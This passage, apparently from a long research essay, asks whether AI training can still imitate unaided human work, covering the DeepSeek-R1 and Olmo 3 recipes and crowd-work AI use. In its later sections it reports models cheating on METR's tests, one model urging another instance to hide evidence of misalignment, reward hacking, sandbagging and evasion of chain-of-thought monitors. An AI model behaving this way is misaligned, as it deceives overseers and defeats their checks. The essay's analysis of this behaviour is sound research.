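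The experiment doesn't show that the aided labels were worse. Agreement among unaided annotators was only low to medium, and GPT-4's suggestions may have captured things they missed. The annotators were crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts, or people with ties to the community, might resist the suggestions more. The model also proposed the whole answer, while in amplification the person writes the answer after asking about parts of it. An annotator who could only ask questions such as "does the speaker mention a doctor?" might have relied more on their own judgement. Nobody trained a model on the labels, so the study covers only one round of a process that would have many.

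A rough calculation suggests what might happen if each new assistant were trained on labels people chose with the previous one's help. Without suggestions, majorities left out 60% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, they left out only 13–19%, so roughly 70% of the labels they would have rejected got through. Suppose, then, that people with an assistant end up 70% of the way from their own view to the assistant's. If people alone would apply a label to 10% of excerpts and a chatbot suggests it for 50%, people using the chatbot would apply it to 38%. If the developer then trains a model to reproduce those choices exactly and uses it as the next assistant, the rate falls to about 30%. Repeating the process brings it to 24%, and after ten rounds it is 11%. The rate approaches the unaided 10% because people move the labels part of the way back to their own view in every round.

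If each copy instead overstates the rate by two percentage points, its suggestions settle at about 17%, so the loop more than triples the copying error. If people accept whatever the assistant suggests, the rate stays at 50% with exact copies and rises every round with copies that overstate it.

Real people won't defer by a constant 70%, and they may defer more as assistants improve. Still, the example shows why the first assistant matters. Amplification starts with a model trained on unaided people, so it would start near 10%. A developer who records people working with an existing chatbot starts at 38% and needs many rounds of accurate copying to reach the rate that unaided people would have given from the start.

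## What current training runs actually imitate

The first round of iterated amplification needs a model of people who work without AI. Ordinary training starts roughly this way, since people wrote most of the text that a model learns to predict in pretraining. The later stages have changed a lot since 2022, when developers hired people to write the answers that a model copied. In the most detailed recipes published since 2025, other models write most of those answers, and part of the training gives the model no answer to copy.

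### Hired writers

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT from early 2022, learned from unaided human work. About 40 contractors wrote answers for a fine-tuning set of roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI didn't need to ban chatbots because ChatGPT did not exist yet. This shows that a developer can fine-tune a model on unaided answers. But the contractors also ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI used those rankings to train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

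Later that year, Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, which replaced some of the human judges. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of principles. A model also chose which of two answers fitted the principles better, and a reward model learned from those choices. People still judged how helpful the answers were, but for harmlessness they mostly just wrote the principles.

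### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's methods in unusual detail. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. It did not deliberately add machine-written text, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned a little from another company's AI.

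DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human solutions would limit the model. People often write up an answer without the doubts and checks that got them there, so training on the write-up leaves those steps out. At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million in total. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor.

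For those attempts, exams and competitions supplied the maths questions and correct answers, but the model produced the working in between without a target to imitate. DeepSeek left proofs out of the maths data because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. A developer who relied on imitation could have kept them, since training a model to copy a proof doesn't require an automatic way to check it.

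R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore prepared thousands of cleaner examples:

1. R1-Zero attempted a set of problems, and DeepSeek kept the solutions that were correct and readable.
2. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
3. A language model rewrote many more solutions, using the annotators' versions as examples.
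4. People checked the results.

The annotators' part of this is an extreme form of AI-aided work, because the model had solved the problem before they started. DeepSeek did this mainly to please users, and cautioned that R1's vivid reasoning primarily reflects DeepSeek's own engineering. For example, R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The model learned to reason before it acquired this voice, but a reader could easily take the voice as a sign that it had learned to reason by copying people.

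After a round of RL on R1, DeepSeek put together its main fine-tuning set of 804,745 examples. About 627,000 of them cover maths, code, science and logic. For these, the partly trained model answered each question several times and DeepSeek kept the correct answers. The other 178,000 (approximately) cover general tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek reused some of these from the fine-tuning set of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. For certain tasks, V3 also wrote reasoning before the answer. Annotators checked the accuracy of the outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no figure for how many of the general answers a person originally wrote.

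DeepSeek also needed a reward for questions that have no checkable answer. It had V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair in randomised order, and kept 66,000 pairs that showed a clear difference. V3 had to write its own answer to the question before comparing each pair. DeepSeek then trained a reward model to predict V3's judgments. This model imitates an AI's estimate of what people would prefer, although DeepSeek describes its reward models as a way to capture human preferences.

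### How the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has released its Olmo 3 models along with their training data, so outsiders can trace the text the models were trained to imitate. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. About three-quarters of it is web pages, and most of the rest is academic PDFs and code.

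The web pages run to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, so some of them are presumably machine-written. The quality filter may have increased their share, because it was a classifier trained on four collections of good text, three of which (OpenHermes, UltraChat and WildChat) consist largely of chatbot output or conversations with chatbots. Pages that scored well could appear up to seven times in the final mix.

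The next stage, midtraining, continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more selective mix of 100 billion tokens. The team labels about 57.5 billion of these as synthetic. Much of that is human writing in a new form, such as Reddit posts that a model turned into flashcards. Some is reasoning by models such as Google's Gemini. Another 5 billion tokens come from Flan, which repackages older datasets, many of them labelled by people, so "synthetic" doesn't always mean a model invented the content.

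In supervised fine-tuning, the larger reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think 32B, learned from 2,253,916 examples. Ettinger and colleagues took most of the questions from existing collections. Models, chiefly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, wrote the reasoning and the answers. Two of the collections, OpenAssistant and Aya, already had answers written by volunteers, but the team kept only the questions and had R1 write new answers with reasoning.

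Training a model to imitate particular AI models also teaches it their quirks. The team filtered out answers that mentioned other developers' models, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

Preference training used 200,000 pairs of answers that no human or AI had judged. In each pair, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B, another Alibaba model, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. The team relied on the larger model to reason better most of the time. The last stage was RL on about 100,000 prompts, with rewards from automatic checks and AI judges.

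The table shows where the targets came from in both runs.

| Stage | R1 | Olmo 3 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from people, with some AI answers on web pages | A mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, mostly from people, with an unknown amount of machine-written text |
| Midtraining | No equivalent given | A mix of 100 billion tokens, about 57.5 billion of them synthetic |
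| First fine-tuning | Thousands of examples that R1-Zero solved, and that people and a model rewrote | None |
| Main fine-tuning | 804,745 examples: about 627,000 from a partly trained R1, the rest from V3's data and other sources | 2,253,916 examples, with answers from QwQ-32B, R1 and other models |
| Preference data | 66,000 pairs that V3 judged | 200,000 pairs from two Qwen3 models, with no judge |
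| RL | About 80,000 reasoning prompts with automatic checks, and 66,000 general prompts with reward models | About 100,000 prompts with automatic checks and AI judges |

Below the pretraining row, no entry consists of answers that people wrote unaided. Some probably survive among R1's general examples.

Other developers seem to work in much the same way. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models mirror the R1 recipe, and many models start from reasoning examples that developers have filtered and polished from existing models. (The book puts R1's first fine-tuning set at more than 100,000 examples, but DeepSeek's own account says thousands.)

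*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a more recent training process, for a Meta model that runs on the user's own device. The model is fine-tuned on a mix of synthetic and human-generated examples, then trained with on-policy distillation. In that stage, the small model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each possible next token at every point in the answer. This is essentially DAgger with a machine as the expert. The final stage is RL, with rewards from automatic checks, reward models and success at tasks.

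### What human answers would cost

A rough calculation shows why developers prefer machine-written answers. The average example in R1's main fine-tuning set has 5,355 tokens, or around 4,000 words. If a person needed one working day to solve each problem and write down every step of their thinking at that length, the whole set would take about 3,200 years of work and cost roughly $320 million at $50 an hour. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for their first 32B reasoning model would cost $2.75 million at market rates, less than a hundredth as much.

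The calculation probably overstates what a developer would need. Both recipes include several answers to the same question, which are easy to generate with a model, and a person's answers could be shorter. InstructGPT's fine-tuning set was about a sixtieth of the size. If each of its 13,000 examples took a person one day to write, the set would cost about $5 million, which any large developer could afford. But InstructGPT was only trained to follow instructions, and nobody has published a run that produced a strong reasoning model from so few demonstrations written without AI.

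### How much imitation is left

Current training still relies on imitation as well as RL. Developing the base model took over 90% of the computing for Olmo 3, and almost all of that went to predicting text. The scores after each stage show that fine-tuning then produced much of the remaining improvement.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
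| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

Olmo got most of its final maths score from copying other models. RL mattered more for following precise instructions that a program can easily check, such as word limits.

The demonstrators, however, were trained with RL. R1-Zero found ways to solve maths problems through millions of rewarded attempts. DeepSeek passed these on to R1 through fine-tuning, and the Olmo team passed some of R1's methods on to its own model in the same way. Such a model is technically an imitator, but Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover it, because the argument depends on the record of human behaviour and there is no comparable record for R1.

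Ettinger and colleagues also found that fine-tuning their model further on reasoning from Qwen3 32B made it worse, which they took as a sign of "approaching saturation on learning from imitation". The same kind of answer became useful again when they paired it with a worse one for preference training. Qwen3 32B is about the same size as their own model. They didn't test unaided work by good mathematicians, which might still have helped.

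Cohen, Hutter and colleagues described a penalty for drift that could in principle keep a model close to its imitative base during RL. The penalty does much less in these two recipes than their description suggests. DeepSeek used a small one for R1-Zero, but replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, about 25 times in all. After the first 400 steps, the penalty therefore measured the distance from a model that RL had already changed. The Olmo team dropped the penalty, which it describes as common practice, and saw no harm to training.

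The base model mostly provides a starting point for RL. RL can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, and pretraining determines its first attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the large amount of maths and code in pretraining with giving the model plausible solutions to choose from. RL therefore depends on human work, but that doesn't guarantee how the model will behave after thousands of steps.

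### Where developers still pay people

Developers still buy human work, especially for tasks that a program can't check. DeepSeek used human annotation to create fine-tuning data for tasks without a reliable reward, and limited RL on those tasks to hundreds of steps. Meta's training mix for Muse Glimmer includes human-generated data for reasoning, coding and multi-step tasks.

Some of this work comes from experts. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. A spreadsheet that an experienced banker builds from scratch is close to the kind of work the proposal would have AI imitate, but OpenAI has not published any rule on whether the bankers may use a chatbot. OpenAI could train a model to reproduce the spreadsheets, or use them as answer keys and reward the model for reaching the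 same figures in its own way.

Recordings of computer work are another source. The research project OpenCUA (2025) recorded what people clicked and typed during about 22,600 tasks on ordinary computers. A recording shows what somebody did but not why, so OpenCUA used a language model to write the reasoning behind each step. A model trained on this data copies a person's actions and a machine's explanation of them. Almost any archive of unaided work would also lack the reasoning, because people rarely write down what they are thinking while they work.

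Robotics has the clearest surviving examples of people demonstrating tasks without AI help. The company Physical Intelligence trained its 2024 model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, much of it from people who steered robot arms through household jobs such as folding laundry. Chatbots are not much help with steering a robot arm. But imitation hasn't been enough here either. For a 2025 successor, the company added reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts, along with human corrections.

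These examples show that developers will pay for demonstrations when they have nothing better, but I found little sign that they require the demonstrators to work without AI.

DeepSeek does not mention a ban on AI help when describing its annotators' work, and the annotators who prepared R1's first training examples started from a machine-generated solution. A data buyer who wanted work done without AI would have to enforce a ban, because people hired to supply data may use chatbots even when told not to.

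### Cheating on tests

The behaviour of finished models offers some indirect evidence about their training. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The results depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task rules out.

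| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

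Programmers sometimes cheat, so a perfect imitator of unaided programmers would too, about as often as they would on the same tasks with the same instructions. METR's post doesn't give that rate for people, so it doesn't show how far GPT-5.6 Sol departs from human behaviour.

Reward-based training still seems the more likely explanation. If a developer rewards code for passing hidden tests, a model that finds out what the tests contain can earn the same reward as one that solves the problem, and training strengthens both habits. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. These models presumably learned from much the same web text, so pretraining probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But a more capable model may find more loopholes, and METR points out that the prompts and exact task wording can affect the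 rate of cheating.

DeepSeek published its rewards, so its experience is more direct evidence. It found that training for too long on the preference reward model could lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what the developer wanted. It therefore used that reward in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage.

Even if RL is the original source of such behaviour, a particular model may have picked it up by imitation. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a new model on the outputs of an older one that cheats on one task in twenty. Unless the developer filters out those attempts, the new model will also learn to cheat on about one task in twenty, without being rewarded for it. Automatic checks wouldn't remove the successful attempts, since cheating succeeds by passing such checks.

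Some of what METR describes has no human precedent. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR include attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. People cover up their mistakes and ask colleagues to help, but no person has ever given orders to a copy of themselves. METR also observed the model reasoning a good deal about the evaluation environment. A programmer working without AI has little reason to wonder whether an AI evaluation is under way. A model could have learned to do so from recent text about AI testing, or from RL in environments that resembled the tests.

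METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these problems. It would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer of them, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. The chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before it answers, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage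 tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages within ordinary-looking text.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. But in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. So Astra seems less inclined to misbehave, though better at hiding what it does when asked to.

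This is weak evidence about the training target. A person who agreed to play a saboteur would also keep the plan out of their notes, so a good imitator of people might do the same. But RL gives a model little reason to write readable reasoning if the reward depends only on the final answer. R1-Zero is a fairly clear example, because it mixed languages in its reasoning. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced performance. A model that copied written human reasoning would mix languages no more often than bilingual people do.

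RL may not be the only cause. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers more than once and so can do more of their work before writing anything down. The safety experts in the article feared that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. If architecture matters this much, a developer could train a model purely on human demonstrations and still be unable to read its reasoning, because imitation constrains only the output.

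OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a further hint in its section on "metagaming", OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In some cases that OpenAI flagged, the model also acted on this reasoning in a way that would undermine the evaluation. We would expect this after a long period of training in which graders decided which behaviour to strengthen, although it too has a human counterpart, since students think about their examiners.

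### What closed developers leave out

The same system card shows how little outsiders know. Its section on data and training has three short paragraphs, one of which only explains the comparison scores for earlier models. OpenAI states that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets", filtered the data, partly to reduce personal information, and used RL to train the model to reason. The section doesn't specify any quantities, who wrote the fine-tuning answers, or whether those people had AI help.

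The most capable models' fine-tuning data might contain a larger share of human work than Olmo's, or hardly any. The published recipes come from developers with particular reasons to copy machines. The Allen Institute had far less money than OpenAI and could take answers from stronger models that were free to use. A company with the strongest model has no better one to copy. It can use RL, sample from its own earlier models, as DeepSeek did, or pay many more experts than a non-profit could afford.

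The system card confirms that RL shaped Astra's reasoning, so Astra does not purely imitate anyone. The card's description of the training data would be the same whether or not OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 demonstrations bought from bankers and lawyers working without AI.

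## Whether unaided human work can still be collected

When OpenAI hired people to write answers for InstructGPT, it could assume that they worked without a chatbot. A developer who wants similar data now has to find people willing to work without AI and a way to check that they did. Most of the evidence on this comes from short online jobs, because researchers depend on them and noticed the problem early. Skilled work that takes days matters more for advanced AI, but it poses rather different difficulties.

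### What researchers see in crowd work

Many datasets come from crowd workers, who do small paid jobs on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers for free-text answers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from an AI. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which its instructions did not forbid.

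The 44% is not an estimate of how much crowd work involves AI, because one researcher may have spotted a single chatbot answer among thousands while another missed hundreds. Among researchers with more than five years of experience, 60% had seen AI answers, perhaps because they had run more studies. Researchers who worried about the problem were also more likely to respond.

Of the 44, 41 had expected some AI use and 31 had taken precautions. Twenty-one warned workers not to use AI, 19 included attention checks (questions that catch people who aren't reading), and ten disabled copying and pasting. Of the ten who expected AI use but took no precautions, five said they were unsure what to do. A researcher whose precautions had worked perfectly would be among the other 56, so these figures don't show that the precautions fail.

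Detection relied mostly on impressions. Of the 44, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style, 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work, and only five used automatic detectors. Twenty-five excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them in the data without any special treatment. This matters for AI training because 38 of the 100 researchers had used crowd work to train machine learning models.

### Where the estimates come from

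Velutharambath and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use LLMs to produce text. The original figure is 33–46%, and it comes from a very small study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and received 46 different summaries. Their classifier marked 21 as machine-written at its ordinary threshold and 15 at a stricter one. With so few summaries, statistical uncertainty widens the range to 20–61%. Summarising is also a task that chatbots do well and people find tedious, so the rate for other work could be much lower.

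*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of research participants reported using LLMs to help them answer open-ended survey questions. This is the share of people who had ever done so, not the share of answers written with AI. According to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), about a quarter of the roughly 800 participants used AI sometimes and fewer than a tenth used it very often. The most common reason was to get help expressing their thoughts. Many also used AI when they found the instructions unclear, which a developer can try to fix.

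In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI, but couldn't independently confirm who had. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people. Even so, the large gap suggests that a developer could avoid much of the problem by choosing suppliers carefully.

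### Asking people not to use AI

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested ways to prevent LLM use on Prolific in July 2023. They randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the summarising task. Some versions asked people directly not to use LLMs, while others only asked for a summary in their own words. Some also made it harder to give the text to a chatbot, by showing it as an image or by disabling copying and pasting. The table gives the estimated share of AI use in each version.

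| | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either obstacle cut AI use by a little over 40%. If a developer bought 10,000 summaries under the best of these conditions, about 1,600 would still involve AI.

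The direct request also seems to have made the remaining human summaries slightly worse, in that they kept fewer of the keywords that carried the essential information. The summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept more of those keywords than the human ones but were more alike. A developer who wants to imitate unaided people should accept the weaker summaries, since that is how people summarise. However, most data buyers reject weak work, which gives workers who expect rejection a good reason to use a chatbot.

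Xu and Malkin got a more encouraging result from a request alone. When they asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI, they suspected none of them of using it. But they had suspected only four out of 50 in the version without the request, so the difference could easily be chance.

When researchers disabled copying and pasting in a survey on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but was still at least 27.5%. The data did not get much better, because an obstacle can stop people from using AI without making them do the work. About 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Another 14% or so sent back no record of their typing, probably because they had tampered with the survey's code.

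### Why detection gets harder as the work gets more valuable

The classifier in the 2023 studies was unusually accurate (99% in the first study's tests) because Veselovsky and colleagues could train it on both ChatGPT's summaries and human summaries of the same abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. A developer who commissions new kinds of work has no earlier human versions for training such a classifier.

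Records of what people do on the page are better evidence of AI use than the finished text. Xu and Malkin mainly looked for people who copied a survey question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's interface, and then deleted the label. Disabling pasting, one of the obstacles above, also removes the best sign of AI use.

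The people whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI worked more slowly than the others, taking a median of 607 seconds compared with 372. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no support to the many researchers who treat fast work as a sign of AI.

Asking people whether they used an LLM also misses many cases. In the 2023 experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues had strong evidence that 31 people had used one, such as impossibly fast work or pasted fragments of ChatGPT's interface, but only 11 of them admitted it. Another 31 people admitted it although the automatic methods had not flagged them.

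Anyone can get around the copy-and-paste check by reading a chatbot's answer on a phone and typing it in. Xu and Malkin reasonably doubt that people would bother on a survey, where retyping saves no time. But it can save a lot of time on expert work. Suppose a task pays $800 for eight hours of work and a chatbot can produce a good draft in ten minutes. Someone who spends an hour retyping and rearranging the draft still saves almost seven hours. The typing record would look fairly normal, and the result might be better than unaided work.

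AI agents that operate a web browser could answer surveys with no person involved. Xu and Malkin found no sign of them among their participants in 2025. When they tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys that were not meant for them. For now, a developer can screen for agents by asking directly whether an AI is answering, but this would not catch an agent built to lie about it.

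### How METR gets people to work without AI

METR needs human work to calculate its time horizons, which depend on how long each test task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who do the tasks generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish as quickly as possible. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, though top engineers would be faster.

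For the main set of tasks in its original study, METR recorded people's screens and audio and reviewed the recordings to prevent cheating. It kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The others failed, were on tasks outside the set, or had problems such as forbidden use of AI tools. METR let people use AI tools in a separate set of eight-hour machine learning tasks, so some of the human scores it compares AI against come from people who had AI help.

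METR's experience also shows that an AI developer would want to copy people who know the work well, as well as being skilled and unaided. METR gave outside contractors real problems from its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81, because the contractor first had to work out how the code fitted together. A model trained on the contractor's recording would learn to work like a skilled person who is new to the code. To copy the maintainer, the developer has to persuade someone to do their own job without AI.

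### Developers who would rather not

METR tried to persuade software developers to do some of their work without AI. Its first study of experienced open-source developers, in early 2025, found that tasks took them about 19% longer when they could use AI. In August 2025 it started a second study with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, so they had to be willing to do about half of their work without it.

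METR (2026) reports that a growing share of developers were unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed also said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person twenty. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers abandoned tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one completed none of these tasks.

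Pay was part of the reason. METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50, although it thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay. METR's trouble shows that the price of hiring unaided programmers is rising, because a developer who gives up AI for a day gives up more each year. It doesn't show that they are impossible to hire, since an AI company could pay more than $50 an hour.

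The missing tasks are a more serious problem for imitation than the missing people. Suppose programmers have 100 tasks, and AI would save a lot of time on 40 of them. If they hold back half of those 40, the share of such tasks in a dataset of their unaided work falls from 40% to 25%. The dataset then underrepresents the work that people most want AI to do. An AI developer can avoid this by choosing the tasks, but then the workers lose the familiarity that made the maintainers so fast.

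### What ordinary records now contain

It would be much cheaper to copy work that people have done anyway, but in software that work is already heavily mixed with AI-written code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

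AI companies are not typical employers. According to METR, about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub come from Anthropic's tool Claude Code. The total share of AI-aided work must be higher, because that figure covers only one tool. METR also counts commits, while Google and Anthropic count code.

Removing the code that AI wrote would not leave a record of unaided work. At Anthropic, the remaining fifth of the code presumably includes corrections to Claude's drafts and parts that Claude could not do. A person who fixes three lines in a 200-line draft behaves very differently from one who writes all 200.

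Estimates of how much text on the wider web is AI-generated vary with what they count. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-engine tools, ran a detector on 900,000 new web pages in April 2025. It found some AI text on 74% of them but classed only 2.5% as entirely AI-written. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in October 2025 that AI generated about half of new English-language articles, and that this share had stopped growing. Both estimates depend on detectors that make mistakes, and neither firm sampled private documents, where much skilled work happens. Still, they suggest that a random new web page is no longer good evidence of how people write without AI.

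Some human work has also stopped appearing. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) cites a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that found a 25% fall in weekly contributions to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, after ChatGPT came out. Filtering machine-written answers out of an archive can't supply the answers that people never wrote because the asker went to a chatbot instead.

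Cai explains that this will not correct itself because a worker who uses AI gets the benefit immediately, while the loss to the shared record of human expertise falls on everybody. In his economic model, people therefore use AI more than would be best for society, and making AI twenty times better at processing data hardly changes this. We can't use such a model to measure the effect in reality, but the incentive is easy to recognise. A lawyer who drafts a contract with a chatbot saves an hour and has no reason to care that the contract is now less useful as training data.

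*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) estimates that AI produces new data at only 8% of the quality of human data, where "quality" means how much new information the data adds. The estimate comes from experiments, mostly in 2023 and 2024, in which models were trained repeatedly on their own outputs. Developers now filter machine-written answers and check many of them automatically, as DeepSeek did for R1, so the figure probably exaggerates the harm in a careful training run. Cai expects human work to remain essential for tasks such as clinical assessments and legal analysis, where feedback is slow and often subjective. In those fields, developers also have no automatic way to tell a good AI-aided answer from a good unaided one.

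### People who have already changed

Even a person who works without any devices may have picked up habits from AI. Xu and Malkin cite research by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, who found that people have become more likely to use words that LLMs use unusually often, such as "delve". Yakura's team studied recorded talks and podcasts, so the change affects speech as well as writing. A few borrowed words do no harm for most purposes, but they make detection less fair, because a person who has read a lot of chatbot text may now write in a style that once suggested a chatbot.

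A loss of skill would matter more. Even if AI did make the Polish endoscopists less skilled, they had first learned to work without it. People who start their careers with AI may never reach the same level. Cai cites studies in which access to AI impaired students' learning and made software developers slower to pick up new skills.

If those findings hold up, unaided work by experienced people will become scarcer as they retire. The developers in METR's second study had a median of ten years' experience, so most had learned to program before chatbots could help. In 2036, few developers with ten years' experience will have learned that way. AI developers therefore have some reason to record unaided experts now, even if they have no immediate use for the recordings.

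### Archives, rooms, recordings and staff

The available remedies address different problems. The table compares them on whether they guard against AI use during the task and against the influence of the person's earlier AI use.

| Source of work | No AI during the task | No earlier influence from AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives from before late 2022 | Very likely | Very likely | Old topics, and usually only the finished work |
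| Supervised room | Yes, if staff control every device | No | Suits tasks of about a day or less |
| Screen recording at home | Probably | No | Misses a second device |
| In-house staff with spot checks | Depends on trust | No | Few people, who may share the same habits |

Archives are the only source that also comes from something close to a world without AI, which is the strictest sense of "unaided". The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a convenient but imperfect boundary, because the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had gone on general sale that June and people had used machine translation for years. A developer who wants code written without AI would need an earlier date, and copies saved at the time, because somebody may have edited a page since it first appeared.

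But archives don't cover current problems, so somebody has to do new work for a model to copy unless the developer trains it only on old text.

A supervised room gives the best assurance that no AI helped during the task. Schools and professional bodies already run exams this way. The developer can keep phones outside and provide computers that have saved reference material but no internet access. But many jobs depend on looking things up, so someone has to decide in advance which pages a programmer or doctor will need and save them.

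Recording at home is more comfortable and reaches more people. If workers explain their thinking aloud, the recording also captures the reasoning that archives and OpenCUA's click records lack. But a screen recording doesn't show a worker using AI on a phone beside the keyboard, so the camera has to show more than the screen. Checking only a sample of tasks can also miss AI use. If a worker uses AI on five tasks and a reviewer checks one task in ten at random, the reviewer has about a 41% chance of checking at least one of those five.

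In-house staff have less reason to cheat if their employer pays them by the hour and does not punish slow work. One researcher in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues preferred a small in-house group with regular random checks. This seems sensible for collecting a few hundred careful demonstrations, but less so when the work needs to come from many different people. That diversity helped the chess networks in Zhang's experiment outplay their sources.

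Archives of work from before AI and new work supervised to prevent AI use could be useful together. Comparing them on the same kinds of problem would show how much people today differ from people who worked before AI. If the two sets look similar on old problems, the developer can put more trust in the supervised work on new ones.

### Money, time and checking

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 demonstrations by experts who cost $100 an hour. The price depends almost entirely on how long the tasks are.

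| | 8 hours per task | 160 hours per task |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | 80,000 hours | 1.6 million hours |
| Pay | $8 million | $160 million |
| Time with 1,000 experts working 40 hours a week | 2 weeks | 40 weeks |
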